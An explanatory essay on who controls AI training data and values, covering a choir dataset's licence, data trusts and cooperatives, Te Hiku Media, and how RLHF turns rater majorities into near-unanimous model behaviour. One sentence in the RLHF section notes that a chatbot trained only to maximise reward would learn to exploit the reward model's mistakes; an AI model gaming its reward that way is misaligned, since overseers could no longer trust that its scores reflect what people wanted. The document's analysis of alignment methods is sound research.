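These contracts protect the singers, but in a different way from a trust. A company's directors generally owe their duties to the company, not to the people it has contracts with. If Serpentine's finances conflicted with the singers' wishes, a trustee would have to put the singers first, whereas the company would have to do only what it had promised them. The company may owe the soloists more, since someone who acts under a mandate often owes fiduciary duties.

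The experiment also did not address the problem of contributors who have no rights to entrust. Choristers singing composed music are legally performers, and the gallery approached them before recording began. The experiment therefore provides good evidence of how to combine existing rights, but little about forum posters or annotators.

### What happened to the recordings

The licence that Serpentine (2025) drew up for the dataset in January 2025 follows the singers' wishes fairly closely. Users may train models for their own non-commercial art, research or private purposes. They must credit the source, and they may not share the recordings, extract a soloist's recording or use a soloist's recording on its own. The standard Creative Commons licence that Ding and colleagues had thought suitable would have let anyone pass the recordings on, so the stricter licence gave the two cautious groups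 in the poll more of what they wanted.

A developer needs Serpentine's permission for commercial use, and Serpentine can refuse or set conditions. The licence does not require Serpentine to consult the choirs first, although Serpentine's agreement with them may.

The licence gives the choirs much more control over the recordings than over models trained on them. A user who breaks its terms must delete every copy of the recordings, but the deletion clause does not mention trained models. Any published model must carry an irrevocable Creative Commons licence, so the choirs could not recall it even if they all wanted to. Perry, Boudiaf and colleagues (2026), in *Govern the Model, Not Only the Data*, identify this lack of control over models as the main gap in the experiment. The choirs consented to training, but they do not decide who may adapt the model, on what terms it circulates, or what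 happens to it after the exhibition.

The licence also does not restrict any use that the law already allows without permission. For example, British law permits some copying of works for computational analysis in non-commercial research, and a licence from Serpentine could not prohibit it.

Few people seem to have used the recordings. Serpentine Arts Technologies' *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset* lists a preview of about six gigabytes as available and both complete versions as unavailable. A copy of the card showed 21 downloads in one month. The licence requires users to follow a code of conduct, but both the licence and the card had a placeholder instead of a link to it. The rules for outside developers, whom the singers were worried about, have had little testing. None of this shows that the governance failed, since the gallery may have had other priorities once its exhibition closed.

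Herndon and Dryhurst again recorded the public for their next project, *Starmirror*, in which visitors sang at the KW Institute in Berlin between October 2025 and January 2026. Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026) reports that the artists added these recordings to the training data for an AI choir, which debuted at a museum in Düsseldorf.

### Cooperatives

In a data trust, a trustee decides for the beneficiaries, whereas the members of a cooperative own it and usually have one vote each. *Empowering Artists, Songwriters & Musicians in a Data Cooperative* (2019) proposes a data cooperative for musicians, modelled on American credit unions, which are customer-owned non-profit banks with almost 100 million members. The cooperative would owe its members a fiduciary duty. Members would keep ownership of their data and could leave with it at any time.

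A data cooperative differs from a credit union in two ways that limit the comparison. It has no income as dependable as the loan interest from which a credit union pays its staff. And a musician who leaves a data cooperative cannot take back what a model has learned from her songs, whereas a credit union member who closes her account takes her money with her.

The proposal includes a safeguard against copying. Outside researchers would send their programs to the cooperative, run them there, and take away only general results, such as average incomes in different countries. This works well for statistics, but a model that can sing like the members is hardly a general result, and releasing it would give away much of what the cooperative was protecting.

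A few cooperatives act for contributors. Switzerland's MIDATA, founded in 2015, lets people store their health records and decide which studies may use them. It does not pay them, because its founders worried that payment would distort people's choices. The TRANSFER Data Trust, also a cooperative, grew out of an art gallery that closed in 2023 and returned its assets to its artists. Perry and colleagues explain that each studio keeps its own archive, with backup copies at the others, and members can withdraw their work. Members vote every quarter on who looks after the archive and share a commission on sales once a year.

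TRANSFER has the advantage of earning commission on art sales, so its income does not depend on AI developers wanting its data. Members who never earn anything from AI also still have a reason to attend the quarterly vote. But Perry and colleagues point out that members cannot withdraw their work from a model already trained on it, so the cooperative has more control over the archive than over anything made from it.

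### European intermediaries and data altruism

The EU has tried to encourage such bodies by regulating them. Its Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, covers companies and cooperatives that arrange access to other people's data. An intermediary may not use the data for its own purposes and must provide its intermediary services through a separate legal entity. If it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must also act in their best interests, a duty similar to a trustee's duty of loyalty but one that does not require anyone to transfer property.

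The act also created data altruism organisations, non-profit bodies through which people can donate data for purposes such as medical research. Donors may recover their costs but receive no other reward. This may suit someone with a rare accent who wants speech software to understand her neighbours, but not a voice actor who wants to be paid for recordings.

Few organisations have taken up the offer, and only a handful had registered for data altruism by November 2025. That month, the European Commission proposed making the rules for data intermediaries voluntary and letting intermediaries run other business within the same company. The existing rules impose costs from the first day, while income is uncertain. Companies that want to profit from data also have little reason to choose a legal form that forbids them to use it.

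State data services such as Finland's Findata and France's Health Data Hub solve the problem of income through public support. They give researchers access to health records, but *Response to the UK Government Call for Evidence on Data Intermediaries* notes that they operate as central platforms and do not act on behalf of individuals. A patient who objected to a project could not expect either service to argue her case.

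### Te Hiku Media

Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, is probably the strongest example of a community controlling speech data. It belongs to five iwi, or tribes, and has decades of recordings of native speakers. In 2018 it ran a competition to collect more, and within ten days about 2,500 people had read out phrases, producing some 310 hours of labelled speech. Te Hiku used the recordings to build software that transcribes te reo Māori, the Māori language.

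Te Hiku's licence for the recordings is based on *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori principle of guardianship, under which someone cares for a thing on behalf of those it comes from. Te Hiku does not claim to own the recordings, but it decides who may use them and requires that the benefits return to the Māori people. It has turned down a company that wanted to buy speech data, and it keeps the recordings off public repositories, where anyone could copy them.

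This works much like a trust, with a guardian, beneficiaries and a duty of loyalty, but the duty comes mainly from the community's own customs. People who know the broadcaster can complain to it in person, and it values its reputation among the iwi more than a licence fee. In 2019 the New Zealand government also awarded the broadcaster's language technology project NZ$13 million over seven years, or about NZ$1.9 million a year, far more than a small dataset could earn from sales.

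Other Indigenous groups have tried to keep this kind of authority attached to their data when it is shared. Perry and colleagues describe labels, developed by the organisation Local Contexts, that record a community's permissions in the data's metadata. The community sets the conditions rather than each individual, which suits songs or stories that no single member has the right to give away. The labels depend on developers reading and respecting them, so they offer weaker protection than keeping the recordings on the community's own computers.

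### Members who do not vote

All these bodies have to decide what their members want, and most members will not tell them. If the 15 choirs had only 300 singers in total, the 37 people in the licence poll were about 12% of those affected, and they may well have been the singers with the strongest opinions. About 30 of the respondents (80%) supported non-commercial sharing.

Low turnout causes more trouble in a cooperative than in a trust, because a small organised group can take control when few members vote. A trustee owes the same duties to beneficiaries who never respond, and English trustees have long acted for small children and people not yet born. Where beneficiaries' interests conflict, the trustee must treat them fairly and cannot favour some just because they are more vocal.

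A data trust can act fairly and still not know what a silent singer would have wanted. The choir survey suggests a reasonable default: permit the uses that people expected when they contributed, and ask again about new ones. The trust would then treat silence as refusal. This would prevent some worthwhile projects, but a singer who has refused can agree later, whereas she cannot withdraw her voice from a commercial model already trained on it.

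A majority should also have limited power over individuals. Choristers can reasonably vote on the price of a shared recording, since every voice is on it, but they should not be able to license a soloist's isolated voice against her wishes. The mandate therefore gives her a separate right. How much each member's vote should count in decisions about a model's values is a separate question.

### Who pays the steward

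Looking after the choir experiment's 483 recordings took the work of curators, a data steward, two law firms and several research partners. A public research grant paid for part of the steward's time. The standard licence is free and non-commercial, so it brings in no money to replace this support.

Suppose a hypothetical body needs £40,000 a year for a part-time steward and some legal advice. With 500 members, each would have to pay £80, and few amateur singers would pay that to look after one recording. With a million members, each would pay four pence. But while a steward can talk with 15 choirs on Zoom and find out that they dislike the word "data", she cannot do that with a million people. The bodies that cost each member least are therefore also the most likely to lose touch with what members think.

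Perry and colleagues warn that when nobody pays the steward, the job usually falls to whoever has spare time and technical knowledge, and that the people a shared resource is supposed to support are often the least able to maintain it. Slides published by ERCIM, a European research consortium, raise a similar worry that data trusts might empower only the least vulnerable people.

Training more stewards would help a little. King's College London's *New Data Empowerment Clinic launches to tackle 'missing profession'* (2025) describes a clinic, opened by Delacroix's centre and funded by a foundation, where students get practical experience of supporting such groups. Grants are a sensible way to start, but contributors who hand over their rights for decades need to know what will happen when the grant ends. A body's founding document could name a successor or return members' rights to them if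 the body closes.

### Developers who can go elsewhere

A body that acts for contributors can only set terms if developers need its data. People hold much of the same information, so each has a reason to sell before the others do. RadicalxChange's *Data Coalitions and Escrow Agents* describes the resulting race to the bottom, in which people sell early and for less because they expect someone else to sell the data anyway. A trust that represented half the speakers of a common accent could not hold out for better terms for long, since the other half could supply a similar dataset.

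Having rare data protects contributors less than one might expect. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a transcription model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. About 1,400 of these hours were labeled Māori, more than four times what Te Hiku had collected through its competition. Te Hiku objected publicly. Some of the labels may have been wrong, and web audio is usually worse than careful recordings. But Te Hiku could not prevent an American company from building a model of its language, even if it refused to sell its own archive.

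A data trust is most useful when it holds recordings that exist nowhere else or controls a supply of new ones. Laws requiring developers to disclose and license their training data would strengthen the trust, because developers could no longer avoid its terms by collecting similar recordings in secret. Without such laws, a trust with strict terms may protect its members' recordings but have no effect on the models that companies sell.

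### Which contributors could use one

Performers are the best candidates for a data trust. They hold rights that they can transfer or license before a recording session, and many already belong to a union or a collecting society that could act as trustee. Gayanne Potter might have refused ReadSpeaker's terms if an organisation with lawyers had read them first. The main danger is that a performer has already signed a buy-out, which leaves no rights for the trustee to hold.

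People whose speech ends up in transcripts need representation more than performers do, but they are harder to organise. In Europe they keep their data protection rights whatever another participant in the meeting has agreed to, though hardly anyone has time to exercise those rights alone. Organising them is hard because the people on a call are not a community, and most of them don't know which companies have the recording. A body that already represents them for another reason, such as a works council in a company that uses an AI notetaker, could object for all the employees before the recording starts, but it could not speak for an outside caller like Brewer.

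A trust would come too late to control forum posters' old posts. On a new forum, users could grant their licence to a trustee instead of the company that runs the site. The trustee could then sell access, spend the money on the forum and refuse developers that ignored deletions. An established company like Reddit, which already sells access to its users' posts, has no obvious reason to agree to this.

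Annotators have the least to put in trust, because their contracts give away their work as they produce it. They could still pool their rights to information. Worker Info Exchange, a British non-profit, helped drivers sue the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to give the drivers more data about how their systems managed them. European annotators could use the same rights to find out why a platform suspended their accounts or how it scored their work, and take the answers to their union.

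## What annotators' judgments do to a model's values

Raters' judgments influence what a model learns to value, but better pay and more information about their own work would not give raters a say in it. Each rating passes through two stages of training before it affects a chatbot's answers, and the second stage can turn a preference held by an ordinary majority of raters into one that nearly all the answers reflect.

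### From ratings to rewards

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell her colleagues what she earns. Answer A advises discretion and answer B encourages openness. The developer shows both answers to 100 raters, and 70 of them prefer A.

The developer first uses these choices to give each answer a numerical score, or reward. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that under this model the chance of a rater preferring A depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

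P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))]

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards, and exp means raising the number e, about 2.718, to the power in brackets. The chance is 50% if the rewards are equal and 88% if A's reward is higher by 2.

Training adjusts the rewards to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. Here the formula has to give 70%, so exp(r(A) − r(B)) must equal 0.7 ÷ 0.3. The reward gap is the natural logarithm of that ratio, or about 0.85. Only the gap matters, so the rewards could be 0.85 and 0, or 5.85 and 5.

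A real reward model may not reproduce this gap exactly, because it has to score an unlimited number of answers with a single set of weights. Adjusting the weights to fit one comparison also affects how the model scores answers in the others. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model can score one answer below another even when every rater preferred the first.

### How a 30% minority almost disappears

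In the second stage, the developer trains the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If training only maximised these scores, the chatbot would learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty from the reward when the chatbot moves away from the starting model. This penalty is a form of regularisation, and a number called β sets its strength.

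Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the formula for the model that strikes the best balance between reward and penalty. For two answers, it comes to:

odds of A over B after training = odds before training × exp(reward gap ÷ β)

Assume the starting model is equally likely to give either answer and β is 0.1, one of the values Xiao and colleagues tested. Dividing the reward gap of 0.85 by β gives about 8.5, so the trained model favours A by roughly exp(8.5) to 1, or about 4,800 to 1. Although 30 of the 100 raters preferred B, the chatbot would give that answer about once in 4,800 conversations.

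The table shows how often the trained model would give answer A for different penalties and majorities, again starting from equal odds.

| β | 70% of raters prefer A | 51% of raters prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 51% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 60% |
| No penalty | 100% | 100% |

Critics of RLHF often use a 51% majority as their example because, without a penalty, the model learns to give only the answers that majority prefers. With the penalty's weight, β, set to 0.1, a narrow majority gains much less, but a clear majority such as 70% still leaves the minority with almost no influence on the model's answers. This can happen without anyone deciding that the minority is wrong, since developers choose β mainly to keep training stable and its effect on minorities is a by-product.

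Minority judgments can be lost even earlier, before the reward model is trained. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce several raters' choices to a single majority label, so the reward model learns only that A beat B, even if 30 raters disagreed.

The starting model also affects the result. Suppose it had learned from its training text to give answer B 99 times as often as A. With β at 1, the trained model would give A only about 2% of the time, even though 70% of raters preferred it. Xiao and colleagues found that very lopsided starting odds were common in the two models they tested, possibly because language models assign lower probabilities to longer answers. The people who wrote the text used in the first stage of training can therefore outweigh the raters without either group knowing.

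These figures describe the end point of training, which developers seldom reach. Stopping early leaves the model closer to where it began, so a real chatbot may keep more of the minority's view than the formula suggests. But Xiao and colleagues cite research from 2023 in which language models often gave the dominant opinion a probability above 99%.

### When raters choose among more than two answers

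With three or more answers, the majority's favourite does not always win. Suppose answer C sets out the case for both discretion and openness. Sixty raters rank A first, then C, then B. The other forty rank C first, then B, then A.

If raters compare every pair, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. C wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of those with B, an average of 70%. Halpern and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by this average, given enough comparisons and no restrictions on the rewards it can assign. The Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule, produces the same ranking. C therefore gets the highest reward, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to both alternatives.

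This can be a good result, because C tells the user about both views and almost everyone finds it acceptable. Critics of the Borda count complain that rewarding broad acceptability favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

The influence of B, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. If the developer had left B out, A would have beaten C by 60 to 40. Another language model usually generates the answers that raters compare, and it may produce many paraphrases of the same idea. Each paraphrase of B would give C more easy wins. The raters' influence therefore depends partly on which answers they are given.

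Reducing each comparison to a majority label would make A the winner again. So would Nash learning, a newer method that looks for a model whose answers no rival model could beat in a majority vote. A developer who chooses between these methods is also making the last of Baum's three choices, how to combine people's views, even if the decision seems purely technical.

### Methods that keep the minority's share

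Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that when there are only two answers, Nash learning always gives the majority's choice, as RLHF does without a penalty. Other methods would preserve the 30%, though in different ways.

Xiao and colleagues replace the usual penalty with a bonus for variety. In theory, the trained model then gives answers in the proportions that the reward model predicts, such as 70% to 30%. In practice, the method removed less than a third of the mismatch on Llama-2-7B, a model with about seven billion weights, lowering their measure of it from 2.23 to 1.57, where 0 would be a perfect match.

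Another way to get proportional results is to pick a rater at random and give her favourite answer, which social choice theorists call random dictatorship. Kim and colleagues show that a developer cannot do this from pairwise comparisons alone, because populations with different favourites can produce identical comparison results. Their method works out which populations could have produced the results and aims for proportions that fit those populations reasonably well. It also limits how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences.

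A developer could instead use a max-min rule, which makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. If each group wants only its own answer, the chatbot should give A and B equally often, so the 30% would get more than a proportional share. The rule usually requires knowing who belongs to which group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that people's preferences may not sort them into stable groups.

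Some researchers therefore model each rater separately. Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning in 2022, in which a developer predicts how every rater in the dataset would judge an answer, then chooses whose predicted judgments should count and in what proportions. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models by learning a reward function for each rater and drawing a jury from them. These methods make the choice of whom to count explicit, but the developer still makes it.

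Proportional answers satisfy fewer users than always giving the majority's answer. If users split 70/30 between A and B, as the raters did, a chatbot that always gives A satisfies 70% of them. One that gives A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies only 58%, because it gives B to some users who prefer A and A to many who prefer B. To serve the minority without this loss, the developer has to let users choose, tailor answers to them, or have the chatbot present both views.

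The calculation also treats every preference as equally strong. Perhaps the 70 raters barely care, while the 30 have seen colleagues underpaid for years. A single comparison from each rater cannot reveal this difference. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some assumptions, two comparisons from each rater give a developer enough information to pursue goals other than counting how many raters prefer each option.

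### Extension, evidence and authority

Whether a developer ought to preserve the minority's share depends on why it asked the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles annotators might have. They may extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may hold authority, so that their decision gives the designers a reason to change the model even if the designers disagree with it.

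Each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| Role | Whom to recruit | What to ask | How to check the work | What to do about disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which answer best fits company policy? | Compare it with the designers' own ratings | Treat it as error; a majority label is usually enough |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Given what you know, is this true? | See whether raters agree | A majority label is usually enough |
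| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Would most people find this offensive? | Avoid tests of agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the system be able to say this? | Avoid tests of agreement | Needs a moral argument; majority rule is one starting point |

If the 100 raters were extending the designers' judgment, losing the judgments of the 30% would do no harm, provided the 70% had understood the policy correctly. If they were supplying evidence about what the public thinks of discussing pay, the split itself was the finding, and training that erased it would be a mistake. If they held authority, the minority might have to accept losing this vote but could reasonably expect to win some others. A training method that favours the same majority on every question would not give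 them that chance.

Coyne finds all three roles in published work, though developers often don't explain which one they intended. OpenAI was unusually clear in its 2022 account of InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its researchers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences", which makes their raters' role extension. Anthropic's researchers wrote in the same year that they let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, which Coyne reads as a search for evidence. Jury learning is closer to authority, because it centers on the question of whose judgment should decide.

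A developer can defeat its own purpose by mixing annotators' roles. It might recruit a wide range of people to learn about different kinds of harm and then average their answers, or ask for the community's view and then drop raters who disagree with the designers. Vague instructions can also mix roles, because a rater told only to choose the more harmless answer may apply company policy, her own conscience or her guess about public opinion, and the reward model cannot distinguish these. A company can also mislead the public by choosing raters who agree with it and then crediting the model's values to human feedback, which shifts responsibility onto people who had little control.

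Coyne recommends giving annotators' judgments different roles for different questions. The designers' preferences can settle whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral. Medical dosages require evidence from people who know the facts, and offensiveness requires evidence about a community's standards. Political controversies call for authority, such as whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. Coyne's election example is not ideal, because a representative group could vote to withhold a plain fact. The case for authority seems stronger where informed people would still disagree, as they might about discussing pay.

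### Why one annotator has no authority

Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has authority simply because she is an annotator. Authority over other people needs a source, such as their consent, fairness, democratic representation or the good results of obeying. Being hired by a vendor to compare answers provides none of these, since nobody elected her and the chatbot's users have never heard of her. She may know more than the designers do, but that only gives them a reason to treat her judgments as evidence.

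A group of annotators could acquire authority if they were a random or representative selection of the population and the designers agreed to be bound by their decisions. Some philosophers similarly defend choosing legislators by lot.

One objection is that raters cannot have authority over a company that employs them and writes their instructions. Coyne replies that governments set up independent agencies and then keep out of their decisions. But a law usually protects an agency's independence, whereas a developer can change vendors, rewrite the question or ignore the result. Ricardo Levario had no such protection when he rated Google's chatbot answers. On Coyne's account, a group in his position would gain authority only if Google gave it up, and Google could presumably take it back.

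### Who the raters are

Developers have published little about the people who supply their ratings, and the most detailed figures are old. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) examined the public documents for six families of models, up to GPT-5 and Claude 4. OpenAI employed about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, more than half of them in South-East Asia and 17% in the United States. Three-quarters were under 35, and about 90% had a university degree. Anthropic's raters in 2022 all lived in the United States; about 68% were white, and over 70% had a degree. Neither company gave comparable figures for later models.

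Neither group was representative of the world's chatbot users, and 40 people could hardly be. This would not matter much if the raters had an extension role, in which they were supposed to reproduce OpenAI's judgment. It matters more when a company describes the result as alignment with human values, as Anthropic did for Claude 3.

Some raters did not know that their judgments would train a model. Anthropic first trained its 2022 reward models on comparisons from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' votes to indicate which text was better. Someone who upvoted a clear explanation of how to bleed a radiator may have done as much to teach a model what a good answer looks like as the person who wrote it.

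Recruiting a more varied group of annotators would help less if demographic traits predicted opinions poorly. Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, asked 100 US raters to score 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 (harmless) to 100 (extremely harmful). Raters who had experienced more online abuse gave higher scores, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. But the raters' demographic and psychological traits together explained only about 2% of the variation in scores. Most of the variation was bound to come from the requests, which ranged from innocent to appalling, but a panel with the right proportions of men and graduates could still miss much of the disagreement.

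*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people and varied both whose ratings trained a model and how the training handled disagreement. It concludes that these two factors together determine how the model behaves. A developer who recruits a diverse panel but then applies a majority label has therefore addressed only the first factor.

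### What survives instructions and filters

A developer's instructions limit how much a rater's own views can influence the reward model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wrote guidelines for raters, answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room and tested how well applicants' ratings matched their own. Coyne notes that they generally turned down applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. An applicant with unusual views about what counts as harmful would have had to set those views aside to get the job.

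Anthropic's 2022 process left more room for personal judgment because it did not select raters for agreement. It discarded comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference and weighted the rest equally, so a strong preference had no more effect than a moderate one.

Some filters test annotators' effort rather than their opinions. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which describes a large international collection of preferences, reports that its organisers removed more than 350 annotators who had failed repeated checks, for example by pasting in the same justification many times or apparently having an AI write it. A test of agreement would also exclude careful annotators who see things differently.

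Raters who pass the checks often disagree. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports 63% agreement among Anthropic's annotators, while two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. If every comparison divided people in the same proportions, 63% agreement would mean a split of about 75 to 25. The example of 70 raters against 30 is therefore quite realistic.

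A comparison also omits the rater's reasons. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) studied what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote about how they wanted an AI model to behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and most other values were each requested by fewer than a quarter of respondents. Some people who asked for truthfulness wanted claims with sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views, so two of them could prefer the same answer for incompatible reasons. Many respondents also distinguished between what a model should do by default and what it should do on request, which a choice between two answers cannot express.

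### Raters who disagree with themselves

All these methods assume that raters have preferences to combine. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should test this assumption first, because people often answer questions they have no settled opinion on. They looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets, PluriHarms and PRISM. PRISM contains scores for chatbot answers and is also the source of the written responses that Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale studied.

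In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person had given an identical exchange scores at least 15 points apart. One rater scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion, and that in 14 others the rater had formed an opinion on the spot. In PluriHarms, they compared ratings of requests that meant the same thing but were worded differently, and about one rating in six changed by more than 30 points. One rater gave the maximum harm score to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, and zero to a paraphrase of it.

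They then used PluriHarms to test what would happen if a developer removed inconsistent raters. They measured how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm, and compared this with the variation in random sets of that rater's scores. They split the raters into a more consistent half and a less consistent half. For each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and took a majority vote on whether it was harmful, counting scores above 50 as a yes.

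The paper's headline result is that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority judgment on 18.6% of requests. Its appendix suggests a lower figure. When only the consistent raters voted, 17 of the 150 judgments changed, or 11.3%. Another 11 changed when only the inconsistent raters voted. That makes 28 in total, or 18.7%, so the headline figure seems to combine both tests. Even 11% is a lot for a routine quality filter, although PluriHarms deliberately includes many borderline requests, where a few votes can change the result.

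The consistent raters were also stricter, with harm scores about 13 points higher on average. A developer who filtered for consistency would therefore make the model more cautious, perhaps unintentionally. The stricter raters were not necessarily right, because requests within one theme can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A rater who gives 90 to everything that mentions self-harm will look consistent, while one who scores a worried parent's question lower than a request for instructions will look erratic. The measure may partly penalise careful judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering for consistency would produce a better reward model.

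They found almost no link between inconsistency and a rater's age, education, politics or other traits, so a company could not avoid the problem by hiring different kinds of people. Working conditions could be part of the cause. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that prolonged stress may shift many raters' choices in the same direction, but they have not yet tested this. Showing raters some items twice would be a cheap first step, which Ghafouri and colleagues estimate would add 5% to 10% to the cost of the work.

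The right response to an inconsistent rater also depends on her role. If she is extending the designers' judgment, they can reasonably replace her. If she holds authority as a member of a representative group, removing her would be like taking the vote from undecided voters. Asking her a clearer question or giving her more time would be better.

### Written principles and AI feedback

Developers increasingly use a language model to compare answers. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model judges which of two answers follows them better. The model's choices then replace human ratings in training. Coyne notes that AI feedback costs much less than human feedback and has matched or beaten it on some tests.

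Anthropic's documents for Claude 2 described the change as a move from values that emerge implicitly from human ratings towards explicit ones. In January 2026 the company published a much longer constitution and said that Claude uses it to produce training data, including rankings of possible answers. OpenAI's related method, deliberative alignment, trains a model to reason about written policies before it answers. For problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics, training may not need anyone's opinion.

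Human raters are still involved in training. Chalkidis quotes Anthropic's statement that data workers choose preferred outputs, evaluate answers and try to provoke harmful ones. Anthropic included a similar statement in its documents for Claude 4 in May 2025. Companies do not disclose how many human comparisons they still use or how heavily they weight them, so outsiders cannot calculate how much influence raters still have. Chalkidis objects that this secrecy also hides the workers.

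AI feedback shifts influence from annotators to other people. Those who write the principles gain the most, and they are usually the company's staff. But a principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" has little effect until something gives "harmful" a meaning. Coyne points out that the model draws this meaning from the text it first learned from, so the people who wrote that text have some influence on its judgments. The raters who helped train the judging model may also have a small influence. None of these people can tell what difference they made.

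Written principles have a clear advantage over ratings because the public can read them and object. If a constitution told Claude to discourage people from discussing their pay, critics could quote the sentence, whereas nobody could find the same bias by reading 100,000 comparisons.

Written principles can also hide disagreement more completely than RLHF does. The 100 human raters split 70 to 30, and the developer could have recorded that split. A single AI judge applying one principle might choose discretion every time, and the training data would then omit the other view entirely. A developer could ask the judge to predict how different groups would answer, but would still need real people to check the predictions.

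Checking AI judges may become one of the most influential jobs left for human raters. Someone who notices that an AI judge is misapplying a principle could, if the company listens, change thousands of its judgments at once. But this work needs fewer people than rating every answer by hand, so most of today's raters would lose their income from rating and the little influence it gave them.

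## How much say contributors should have over a model's values

Raters, forum posters and the people who write a company's principles all influence a model's values, but nobody has settled how much influence they should have. Political philosophers face a similar question when they ask who should vote in an election and whether every vote should count equally. Many start from the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it (Fung and Gray, *The All-Affected Principle*, 2024).

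This principle takes no account of contribution, and it excludes people as well as including them, as *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out. Someone whose forum posts helped train a chatbot has no claim under it if the chatbot makes no difference to her life, while a call-centre worker who has never posted anything may have a strong claim because she could lose her job to the chatbot.

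Philosophers disagree about whether the principle applies to companies. The political scientist Robert Dahl, whose version is best known, wrote about governments, but most of the writers in Fung and Gray's collection extend it to other organisations. A developer might reply that anyone who dislikes its chatbot can use another. This is a reasonable answer to customers, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, accept that they can legitimately put pressure on a firm by leaving it. But a performer whose voice a chatbot imitates may never have been a customer, so she can't apply that pressure.

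### One decision under four rules

Suppose 1,000 people must decide whether a model may imitate the voices of ten performers among them, and everyone votes for whatever benefits them. If imitation is allowed, each performer loses 50 units of wellbeing, partly from losing work and partly from hearing her voice used to say things she never said. Each of the other 990 people gains 0.4 units from having more voices to choose from. The performers supplied 20% of the recordings that trained the model, 90 of the others supplied the remaining 80%, and 900 people supplied nothing. These figures are invented.

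| Rule | For imitation | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote each | 990 | 10 | Allowed |
| Votes in proportion to recordings supplied | 80 | 20 | Allowed |
| Votes in proportion to gain or loss | 396 | 500 | Forbidden |
| Veto over one's own voice | No vote | No vote | Forbidden for each performer who refuses |

The performers lose the contribution-weighted vote even though each supplied 2% of the recordings, compared with about 0.9% for each of the 90. Their contribution gives them extra votes, but it doesn't measure how much they could lose. If a model can copy a voice from a short clip that a user uploads, a performer can lose all 50 units without even having contributed any recordings to its training.

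### An equal say for everyone affected

In 2007 the political philosopher Robert Goodin argued that everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on every decision that might affect them. One of his reasons was that the outcome of a vote determines whom it affects, so nobody can list the right voters beforehand. That electorate would be enormous, but a chatbot with a billion users already affects people in almost every country.

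Equal votes also avoid an argument about whose interests matter more. In his chapter of Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024), Goodin accepts that people have different amounts at stake in different decisions, but hopes these differences roughly balance out when voters elect representatives to decide many matters. Performers have more to lose than most people over voice imitation, as patients do over medical advice. A document that sets out a model's values covers both subjects and many others, so equal votes on who should write it would be fairly easy to defend.

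The defence is weaker if people vote on each question separately. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who favours it, and very little to the other two, who oppose it. With equal votes, every proposal fails by two to one, and all three people lose what matters most to them. Representatives could prevent this by trading support, but members of the public can't do so when a developer polls them one question at a time.

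Small groups may also lose repeatedly. Abizadeh argues in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy* that majority rule conflicts with political equality because it ignores the power of numbers, and so cannot explain why members of persistent minorities are unequal. The ten performers each have the same vote as everybody else, but the other 990 people never need their support.

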